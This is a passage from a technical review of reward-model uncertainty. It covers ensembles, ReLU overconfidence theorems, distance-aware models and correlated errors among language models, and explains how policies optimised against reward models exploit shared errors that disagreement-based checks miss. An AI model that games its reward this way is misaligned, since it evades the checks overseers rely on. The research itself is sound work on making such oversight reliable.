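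Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles "practically eliminate" the decline in best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Both papers found that an ensemble beats a single reward model, but they disagree about how much of the problem remains. Most of that disagreement probably comes from differences in where their labels came from.

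In the experiments with a gold model, an error means a difference from another neural network, so if the gold model also overrates long answers, a long answer counts as a success. The experiments also added artificial noise by reversing labels at random. This creates errors with no consistent direction, which different networks may fit differently, and averaging and disagreement handle such errors best. Human judgments can have consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every ensemble member learns those.

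Coste and colleagues looked for failure mainly in the gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues also checked how the form of the responses had changed, which matters because a system that doubles the length of its summaries might still score very well. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that they trained each language model roughly to convergence, whereas some of the intermediate results from Coste and colleagues, who tracked the scores during training, may come from models that had not yet fully exploited the reward.

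The type of ensemble can't explain the difference. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seeds, which Eisenstein and colleagues found worked less well than varying the pretraining seeds. If only the type of ensemble mattered, the gold-model experiments by Coste and colleagues should have had the less favourable results.

### The evidence from 2026

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models. It examines how well the estimates detect errors, rather than whether they improve outputs. The reward models are built on language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and trained on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 preference comparisons. All are tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

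None of the four methods consistently performed best, and starting from a model tuned on preference data mattered more than the choice of method. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, so their results may understate how well their uncertainty methods can work. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

The comparison depends on a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. If $W$ is the share of all predictions that are right, $C_T$ the share that are confident and right, and $C_F$ the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

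$$\frac{C_T}{W + 0.2\,(1-W)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-W) + 0.2\,W}$$

Suppose two reward models each get 80 of 100 comparisons right. The first is confident in 40 of its correct predictions and 2 of its mistakes, and scores 0.42. The second is confident in 60 correct predictions and 10 mistakes, and scores 0.44. The second ranks higher, although 14 percent of its confident predictions are wrong, compared with 5 percent for the first. That trade-off may be sensible for choosing training data, but someone who wants to catch rare, harmful guesses would prefer the first model. The researchers acknowledge that their score involves such trade-offs.

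*RewardUQ* also leaves out the conditions that caused the most trouble in the earlier experiments. It uses a single benchmark and does not search for responses that score highly. The researchers chose this design to measure the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning, so the results do not show how well the methods work when responses are selected for high scores. The study did not test ensembles with separately pretrained members, which worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

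Pan and colleagues also tested error detection directly, by measuring the accuracy of the predictions each method was most certain about. On three preference datasets, deep ensembles and dropout generally did better than random selection, but by amounts that varied across datasets and measures. Their own method, which predicts intervals, did best. Like Gleave and Irving's correlation, this suggests that disagreement contains some information about errors on ordinary test data, though not a dependable amount.

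*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result for selection by disagreement, and cites the weak correlation Gleave and Irving found as a precedent. It also warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors once an optimiser searches for them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with evaluators from four model families, Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral, which might seem to offer more variety than five seeds. Each evaluator judged whether a solution to a school maths problem was good, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities for answering "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising.

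These evaluators were general language models responding to a prompt, not reward models fitted to human comparisons, and one of the four was the model in training. The experiment shows that averaging over several model families isn't enough to prevent reward hacking, but it didn't test a penalty for disagreement, because the reward was a plain average.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious early training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of a language model on preference data, each with a different limit on how far it could move from its starting point. They then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of damage was 31 for the version with the loosest limit, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the tightest.

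This gives a perfect rank correlation, but three values in random order would line up that way one time in six. Average disagreement was also highest for the version with the tightest limit (2.09, against 1.80 for the loosest), even though its responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that tight limits push responses outside that data, but their own distance measurements contradict this. Although the pattern could easily be chance with only three versions, an ensemble and a distance-based novelty score would have ranked the versions in opposite orders in this experiment.

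## Do neural networks become overconfident far from their training data?

In those tests, optimisation moved responses away from the reward models' training data in many ways at once, and nobody controlled how far. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) considered a much simpler case, where one input moves ever further in a fixed direction. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, they proved that a common type of classifier then assigns a probability close to 1 to a single answer.

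### The theorem

The result concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and returns that input. Otherwise it is off and returns zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input. A network has finitely many units, so their on-off patterns divide the possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.

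Multiplying an input by 2, by 3 and so on moves it outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. After its last crossing, the ray stays in one region, where each class's score changes linearly along the ray. Unless the leading classes have the same slope, the gap between their scores grows without limit. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives the top class a probability that tends to 1. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical slopes within a region, a condition they expect any normally trained network to meet.

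Suppose a network classifies towns as good or bad using $x$, the number of parks per thousand residents, which is between 0 and 2 for every town in its training data. Its score for "good" is $\max(0, x)$ and its score for "bad" is $\max(0, 2-x)$.

| Parks per thousand residents | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" | Difference | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
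| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Beyond $x = 2$ neither unit switches again, and each extra park adds a point to the difference. At 10 parks, the network gives a probability close to 1 that the town is good, although no judge has seen a town like it and it may have little room left for houses. The theorem covers only the network's confidence, not whether its answer is wrong. If people really did value parks without limit, its high confidence would be justified.

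Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Dividing all scores by 10, a common way to make a classifier less confident, lowers the probability at 10 parks to 0.73, but it rises back to 0.99995 at 100 parks. Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence here is high.

A reward model that compares two responses acts as a two-class classifier, since its preference probability depends on the difference between their scores. If the model is a ReLU network, its score for a single response also eventually rises or falls linearly along most rays in input space. Best-of-n picks only from the responses whose scores rise.

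Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs with a fixed range, such as the pixel values in images. To lower confidence on meaningless images, they trained networks to give all classes equal probability on random noise. The networks still made confident predictions on images close to the noise, so a stronger version of the method searches around each noise image for the most confident prediction and trains the network to be less confident there.

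### Uncertain weights

The theorem assumes a single fixed set of weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, instead gave the weights a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. For two-class ReLU networks, they proved that confidence then approaches a limit below 1. If the score difference has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the probability of the first class is approximately

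$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}v}}\right)$$

Suppose the slope along a ray has mean 1 and standard deviation $s$. At distance $d$, the difference has mean $d$ and variance $s^2d^2$. The numerator and denominator both eventually grow in proportion to $d$, so the fraction levels off at about $1.6/s$. The limiting confidence is 0.69 for $s = 2$, 0.83 for $s = 1$ and 0.96 for $s = 0.5$. For $s = 0.158$ it is 0.99996, which is no more useful as a warning than a confidence of 1.

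Far enough from the training data, each possible network gives a probability close to zero or one, so the averaged probability is roughly the share of networks whose slope is positive. It returns to one half only if about half of the networks have a positive slope.

Kristiadi and colleagues also proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to limit confidence far from the training data, which supports the Bayesian linear head described earlier. Under their approximation, the network's choice between the two classes never changes, so the method does not reduce accuracy. In a value model, the doubtful option therefore still wins the comparison, but with a lower probability. A wider distribution lowers confidence further, but also does so for familiar inputs.

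*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the remaining overconfidence to the rate at which variance grows. The mean grows in proportion to distance and the variance with its square, so the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate. The paper adds a term equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLUs, more of which switch on as the input moves outwards. Variance then grows with the cube of distance and confidence approaches equal probabilities, though the fall can be slow. With $s = 0.158$ and an added variance of $0.01d^3$, confidence is 0.98 at a distance of 10, 0.83 at 100 and 0.62 at 1,000. The mean score doesn't change, so the method would affect best-of-n only under a rule that penalises variance.

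### Models that return to their starting point

Some models are designed to become less certain far from their training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on its training examples. The bumps shrink towards zero far from all of these examples, so all classes get nearly the same score. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for this to happen. Suppose there are two classes, the bumps have the form $e^{-r^2}$ at distance $r$, and the weights for the two classes differ by 10 in total. Confidence is then within 0.01 of one half wherever the nearest training example is more than 2.5 units away.

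A Gaussian process with a bell-shaped kernel does the same for a score and its uncertainty. Suppose every option starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and people then give the option at position 0 a value of 2. At distance $d$ from that option, the mean becomes $2e^{-d^2/2}$ and the variance becomes $1 - e^{-d^2}$. One unit away, the mean is 1.21 and the standard deviation is 0.80. Three units away, they are 0.02 and almost exactly 1. The mean minus one standard deviation therefore falls from 2 at the judged option to 0.42 at one unit and −0.98 at three, so a search for high penalised scores would not improve its result by moving outwards.

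*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. SNGP, which uses a Gaussian process as its output layer, is designed to give a deep network this property. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on distance from the boundary between classes, so it becomes more certain as an input moves away from that boundary, even if the input is also moving away from all the training data.

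The argument for distance awareness is that if unfamiliar inputs could have any label, giving every label equal probability minimizes the worst-case loss. The researchers acknowledge that this is conservative, since a network trained on trucks but not pickup trucks has good reason to lean towards "truck" when shown a pickup. A value model built on the same principle would not rate the good town on floating platforms as good.

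The guarantee weakens as networks get deeper. SNGP lets each layer stretch or shrink distances by at most a chosen proportion. If that proportion is one half, ten layers could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58-fold. Networks usually can't preserve distances exactly, because they compress their inputs into fewer numbers. Still, Gillis and Trappenberg rate several distance-aware methods in the top tier for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. These methods use a fraction of the computing resources that deep ensembles need, though Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard.

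### Five straight lines

The following example applies the theorem to an ensemble of value models, using invented slopes. Suppose that five ReLU members have reached their last regions along some ray, and that their scores at distance $d$ are $0.8d$, $0.9d$, $1.0d$, $1.1d$ and $1.2d$. The mean is $d$ and the standard deviation is $0.158d$.

| Distance | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest member | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus variance |
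|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.58 | 8 | 8.42 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.16 | 16 | 16.84 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 32 | 33.68 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 15.81 | 80 | 84.19 | −150 |

The mean is always 6.3 times the standard deviation, so the lowest member's prediction and the mean minus one standard deviation both keep rising as $d$ grows. A system that maximises either of them keeps choosing options further out. The variance rule, $d - 0.025d^2$, peaks at $d = 20$ and then falls, but the position of the peak depends only on the slopes and the strength of the penalty, not on where the training data end. Subtracting half the variance would move the peak to $d = 40$. If people had judged options only up to $d = 2$, the variance rule would still give its highest score to an option ten times further out.

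Disagreement still works as a flag here, as long as the system measures it in scores. With the earlier standard deviation threshold of 0.5, the ensemble flags everything beyond a distance of about 3.2. The disagreement would barely show in preference probabilities, as with other extreme scores. At $d = 10$, all five members give the option a probability above 0.999 of beating one with a score of 0.

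The lowest-member rule would also turn back if even one member had a negative slope. But members that fit the same data may well slope the same way. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) reports small experiments in which ordinary ReLU networks typically continued whatever trend they had fitted at the edge of the training data. If judges have only seen towns where more parks were better, every member is likely to continue that trend.

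### Classes the networks had never seen

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got more encouraging results when they introduced deep ensembles and tested them on unfamiliar pictures. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. None of the ten available answers was right, so the networks should have been uncertain. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks to the ensemble, and much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which remained almost certain about some letters. Ensembles trained on house numbers were also less certain about photographs of objects, and ensembles trained on pictures of dogs were less certain about pictures of other things.

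These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies to inputs multiplied by a large number, whereas the pictures of letters have the same range of pixel values as the pictures of digits. The results show that more ordinary unfamiliar inputs don't always make a network certain.

The ensemble agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. This is a harmless version of the town with rigged surveys: an unfamiliar case has the features of a familiar one, and every member responds to them. The researchers also used fixed collections of letters and did not search for the letter that would get the most confident prediction. Such a search would be closer to what best-of-n does.

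In a small test of numerical prediction, they trained networks to learn a cubic curve from 20 noisy points. The spread of predictions from five networks trained only to minimise squared error was a worse guide to uncertainty than intervals from networks that also predicted the noise. This matters because most reward-model ensembles rely on the spread of scores alone.

### Drift towards a constant

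*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) challenges the idea of runaway confidence more directly. It found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without using the input, such as the overall frequency of each class. The pattern appeared across eight data sets, with several loss functions and with both image networks and a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

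They measured unfamiliarity by training a separate classifier to distinguish new inputs from training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant. The evidence is weaker for language. The only text data set consisted of Amazon reviews by new users, and the researchers kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so this selection may explain part of the drift toward the constant.

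In the image networks, unfamiliar inputs produced features that matched the weight matrices poorly. The signal shrank from layer to layer until the output depended mostly on the biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds regardless of the input. The biases alone gave roughly the best constant prediction.

In one of the experiments, a simple value model predicted the reward for each possible label of a picture, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for picking a given label blindly is −3.5. As the pictures became noisier, the predicted rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier never abstained. A developer can therefore get cautious behaviour without any uncertainty estimate, if the values that the predictions drift towards happen to favour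 the cautious option.

Bradley–Terry training does not determine the constant, but the centring penalty described earlier would make zero the best choice, so an unrecognisable response would score about average. This is a fairly safe default when some of the other candidates are familiar and good.

A reward model's default prediction for unfamiliar inputs can also be a high score. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B to predict a reward of 1 for correct answers to factual questions and 0 for wrong ones. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The training answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge were all correct in one version and all wrong in another. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and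 the second's towards 0.

In this study, a handful of difficult training examples determined the reward model's score for everything it didn't recognise. In reinforcement learning with such models, overestimates did more damage than underestimates. Reward models that avoided high scores for unfamiliar inputs led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

If all members of an ensemble drift towards the same constant, their disagreement shrinks as options become less familiar, which is the opposite of what happened with the five straight lines. If option A were less recognisable and each of its five scores moved nine tenths of the way to zero, the standard deviation would fall from 2.09 to 0.21, below the threshold of 0.5. The mean would fall to 0.3, so the system would be unlikely to choose the option. But it would also overlook an excellent option without flagging it, and a disastrous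 one would look average. In the version of the Llama experiment where the default was 1, members fine-tuned on the same data would probably agree on a high score.

With classifiers, drift raises the entropy of the averaged prediction even if the ensemble members agree completely, so the rise in entropy on unseen letters doesn't by itself show that they disagreed. But Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also observed more disagreement on letters that looked less like digits, so drift can't fully explain that rise.

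### Transformers and language models

The ReLU theorem doesn't carry over directly to the transformers used as reward models. Their attention layers multiply activations by one another, so the output isn't piecewise linear. Text also consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be scaled up the way a list of numbers can. Most transformers also use layer normalisation or something similar. In its basic form, layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, which removes any growth in overall size. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

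Ziomek and colleagues proved that, for some training sets, the expected outputs of infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks without normalisation grow without limit. Adding a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every training set and input. They extended this result to many other architectures in which normalisation follows the first linear layer. In their experiments with ordinary small networks, the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off outside the training data.

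The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues proved that architecture alone can't provide it, because some networks with layer normalisation can fit the data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs. The bound grows with the number of training examples and may be very loose.

A bounded score can still be far too high. Normalising a list of 4,096 features gives it a length of 64, before any learned rescaling. If the weights of the final scoring layer have a length of 1, scores can range from −64 to 64, and a lead of 10 already implies a probability of 0.99995. If the five straight lines levelled off at $d = 20$, the mean minus one standard deviation would stop rising at 16.8, still far above the score of any option within the judged range.

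Layer normalisation doesn't prevent drift either. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found similar patterns in small image networks with and without it. A value model with layer normalisation could therefore level off at a high score for one unfamiliar option and fall back to a default for another.

Recent measurements suggest that language models disagree with each other more on unusual text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in their random seed and found, at four model sizes, that the pairs disagreed more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web pages. This counts against the idea that models generally come to agree on unfamiliar text, at least for models that predict the next token.

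Larger models also disagreed less with one another on unusual text. On recent web text, the fitted trends imply 24 to 37 percent less disagreement among models ten times as large. A disagreement threshold set on small models would therefore flag fewer inputs when used on large ones.

Language models can also be confidently wrong in different ways. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives an example where one model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a factual question and another model keeps giving a different one. Each looks certain on its own, and only comparing their answers reveals the problem. The paper reports that disagreement in meaning among a few open-weight models of similar size reliably identifies such errors. This may work less well for value judgments. A factual question has many possible wrong answers, so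 two mistaken models often disagree. But when models judge which of two responses is better, only one choice is wrong, so two mistaken models must agree.

### Typical options and selected ones

Overconfidence far from the training data has been proved for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs. For typical unfamiliar pictures, the evidence mostly suggests that networks become unsure or fall back on a default answer. No comparable theorem or body of measurements covers transformer reward models. The claim that networks are overconfident exactly where it matters is therefore too strong if it refers to every unfamiliar option.

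The claim that networks become overconfident far from their training data has better support for the options that a system selects. Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe two exceptions to the drift toward a constant prediction, and both resemble the options that selection favours. In the first, they altered pictures of digits to mislead a classifier. Although the altered pictures were less like the training data than ordinary digits were, the predictions for them were further from the constant, and the features inside the network were larger. In the second, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages when the pictures had speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

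A value model that drifts to a safe default on nearly all unfamiliar options can still fail when it is used to pick the highest-scoring option from a large pool. If a few unfamiliar options trigger one of its learned rules and get very high scores, the pool is likely to contain one of them. The habits that reinforcement learning exaggerated in the ensemble tests, such as answering in lists, also look more like learned rules applied too widely than like a return to a default. The drift experiments reported averages over whole test sets, which don't show how often such exceptions occur among the highest scores.

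## Why can every member agree and be wrong, and can training prevent it?

An ensemble flags a bad extrapolation only if its members extrapolate differently. Option C is the case where they don't: all five members score it between 3.8 and 4.2, but it is worth 1. To see how much of an error disagreement can reveal, write member $k$'s score as

$$r_k = r^* + b + \varepsilon_k$$

where $r^*$ is the option's true value, $b$ is the error that all members share, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the member's own error, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Subtracting the ensemble's mean $\bar r$ from each score cancels both $r^*$ and $b$, so the spread depends only on the members' own errors. On average,

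$$\text{spread}^2 = s^2, \qquad (\bar r - r^*)^2 = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

For C, $b$ is about 3 and $s$ about 0.16. The spread is 0.16, and the typical error of the mean is 3.001 with five members and 3.000 with a thousand. This table compares C with two other cases in which a single member is also typically wrong by 3 points:

| Shared error $b$ | Own error $s$ | Spread | Error of the mean of 5 | Error of the mean of 100 |
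|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When the members' errors are all independent, their disagreement reveals the error and averaging their predictions removes most of it, but neither happens when nearly all of the error is shared.

The cautious rules don't help either, because they leave a shared error unchanged. Multiplying the spread by a safety factor also fails, because C and the familiar option F have the same spread. A factor large enough to cover the error in C would make F look just as doubtful.

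### How often different models make the same mistake

In practice, $b$ varies from option to option. Suppose it averages zero over many options and has variance $\tau^2$. The errors of any two members then have a correlation of $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, and averaging $K$ members reduces the squared error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

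This number never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many members there are.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the two parts in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), using Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight language models and measured errors in powers of ten. Two answers from the same model to the same question had an error correlation of 0.91. Averaging 30 answers from one model cut its error by a median of 1.7 percent. If each error had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the cut would have been 74 to 79 percent. Repeated answers from one model resemble dropout more than an ensemble because they come from one set of weights, but even answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59.

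Choosing the better of two responses is closer to what a reward model does. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges on pairs where the better response was known. Five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, made up a panel of ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A second panel contained GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. These models were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was wrong on 6.7 percent of pairs, compared with about 2 percent if their errors had been independent.

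*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of three older models (GPT-4o, a Claude and a Gemini), and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

| Task and members | Error correlation | Five members are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses, open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Comparing responses, three frontier judges | 0.56 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
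| Fermi problems, different models | 0.59 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts, three older models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Fermi problems, one model repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because some correlations describe right-or-wrong answers and others describe the size of numerical errors. None of these systems was an ensemble of reward models fitted to human comparisons. The members of such an ensemble usually share more than these models do, including starting weights and labels, so there's little reason to expect their errors to be more independent.

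Correlated errors harm averaging more than they harm flagging by disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, including about nine tenths of those the vote got wrong. A rule that flagged any dissent would have caught those mistakes, though it would also have flagged many correct votes.

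Such a rule misses the cases in which every member is wrong, and the average correlation between members' errors is a poor guide to how common those cases are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 percent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46, but a standard statistical model fitted to that figure predicted far fewer joint failures. It needed a correlation of 0.88 to match the observed number. Sixteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that flags miss more errors than the pairwise correlations imply.

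Hossain and colleagues found a related problem when a group of judges fails together. They flipped the correct answer on up to 20 percent of pairs, choosing pairs where the judges most swayed by the order of the responses already favoured the response that the flip would make wrong. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, as if the ten judges had become more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable.

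### Where shared errors come from

Mistakes in the labels are the most obvious source of shared error. If people consistently overrate confident answers, every member that fits their comparisons will too, and more comparisons from the same people will lower the ensemble's estimated uncertainty.

Pretraining is another source of shared errors. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, changing the pretraining seed made reward models more varied, but every model was still pretrained on text from the same collection. If high satisfaction nearly always appears alongside good lives in that text, each network may learn to represent the two as one thing.

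The members also share an architecture and a training method, which can lead them all to the same solution even when many others fit. In the towns example, survey results may be much easier to infer from a description than the quality of people's lives. All five members might then learn $u = 2$ and $v = 0$, although other values also fit the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses. They also suggest that training a language model can push its responses away from this boundary into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors.

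It is hard to tell how much each source of shared error contributes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture added about 8. Most of the agreement therefore remains between models that share neither. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies and architectures. Replacing each member of an ensemble with a more accurate model may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share on which all members agree.

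Errors in the answer key can make this kind of agreement look worse than it is, because all the models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question are counted as sharing a mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this by removing the 5.5 percent of their questions they had flagged as possibly having wrong answers, which changed the average shared error by only about 5 percent. They also found that all 15 models tended to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. This explained a median of 17 percent of the shared error, so most of it remains unexplained.

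Choosing ensemble members that write differently might make them less likely to agree on wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similarly 38 models put text together by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Across ten unrelated tests, pairs with the least similar text had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most similar text. Similarity in meaning made no such difference. The study only compared existing pairs of models, and nobody has yet shown that an ensemble chosen this way detects more errors.

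Letting the members consult each other makes their shared error harder to detect. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models read one another's estimates and revise their own over three rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93 percent, while the shared error fell by about 1 percent.

### Ten networks and a bumper

Networks can share an error even when every label is correct and they have no pretraining. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks to imitate a physics simulator that computes how a steel bumper beam deforms in a frontal crash. The simulations differed only in the thicknesses of two steel parts. The networks had different starting weights and received the training data in different orders. Chavare trained them on 85 simulations and tested them on five more. The main test was to predict how far one point on the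 front of the beam moves, at 101 moments during the crash.

The ensemble's band extended two standard deviations either side of its mean prediction, which should contain the simulator's answer about 95 percent of the time. Chavare also tested a single network that used Monte Carlo dropout with learned dropout rates.

| Test run | Ensemble, share covered | Ensemble, width of band | Dropout, share covered | Dropout, width of band |
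|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 2.4 mm | 100% | 14.5 mm |
| 37 | 6% | 3.7 mm | 100% | 14.3 mm |
| 83 | 65% | 10.0 mm | 100% | 15.3 mm |
| 5 | 67% | 11.1 mm | 100% | 12.6 mm |
| 33 | 67% | 11.1 mm | 100% | 14.1 mm |
| Average | 42.2% | 7.7 mm | 100% | 14.2 mm |

On runs 16 and 37, nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly and were wrong in the same direction. Their typical error was only about 2.5 percent, but their disagreement was far smaller. The better coverage on the other runs came mostly from the tenth network, which had trained badly. It had an error of 6.7 percent, and its stray predictions widened the band. If it had trained as well as the others, the ensemble would have been more accurate, but its bands would have been even more misleading.

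The thicknesses in the test runs came from the same range as in the training runs, so the networks weren't extrapolating. They had the same 85 simulations, design and training procedure, and the shared error must have come from some combination of these.

Dropout's uncertainty bands contained the right answer in every run, partly because they were always wide. Its average error was 4.5 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the ensemble. The bands were nearly the same width in every run, and the rank correlation between their width and the size of the error was only 0.2. They therefore give an engineer a useful safety margin but are a weak signal of which prediction to doubt. The test was also small, with five runs and one point on a beam.

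Ensembles did better in a larger study. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction over the surface of a car. The bands were again too narrow and covered 68 percent of values instead of 95. The researchers then used 100 other cars with known answers to calculate how much to widen the bands, and made them 2.6 to 3.4 times as wide. Coverage rose to 95 percent on new cars of the same body style, and stayed there on two body styles that were not in the training data.

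Rescaling works when the ratio of shared error to disagreement stays about the same, as it evidently did for those cars. Finding the ratio requires known answers, and rescaling can't help where the ratio varies, as it does between F and C. The ensemble's disagreement was also poor at detecting notchbacks, one of the new body styles. In pairs of one familiar car and one notchback, disagreement was higher for the notchback 56 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. For estate cars, which differ more from the familiar cars, the figure was 88 percent.

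### Ensembles that stop disagreeing

Averaging can also shrink disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) considers an ensemble in which each member is the average of $M$ models. If the individual models' scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard deviation between the averages is $s/\sqrt{M}$. For option A, where the five members strongly disagreed, $s$ was 2.09. If each member were the average of 25 such models, the standard deviation between members would be about 0.42, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so A would not be flagged.

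This adds no information about A. The total variance is still about 4.4, but 4.2 of it is now within the groups, so comparing the groups' averages doesn't measure it. Kirsch calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse".

Few developers build ensembles of ensembles, but Kirsch suspects that a single large network may itself act like an ensemble. A wide layer sums the contributions of many units, which could cancel out their differences much as averaging models does. Two wide networks would then agree even though the parts within each disagree.

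Kirsch first tested explicit groups by dividing 24 image classifiers, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, into groups of equal size, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them about pictures of house numbers collapsed and became somewhat less useful for distinguishing these pictures from familiar ones. In a small numerical task with four training points, disagreement between groups shrank even far from all the data.

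The next test compared ensembles of ten networks, with a different network width in each ensemble, all trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set. Wider networks disagreed less about ordinary digits, ambiguous digits, and pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. Their accuracy on digits hardly changed, so better predictions don't obviously explain the drop in disagreement. But the ensembles of wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits.

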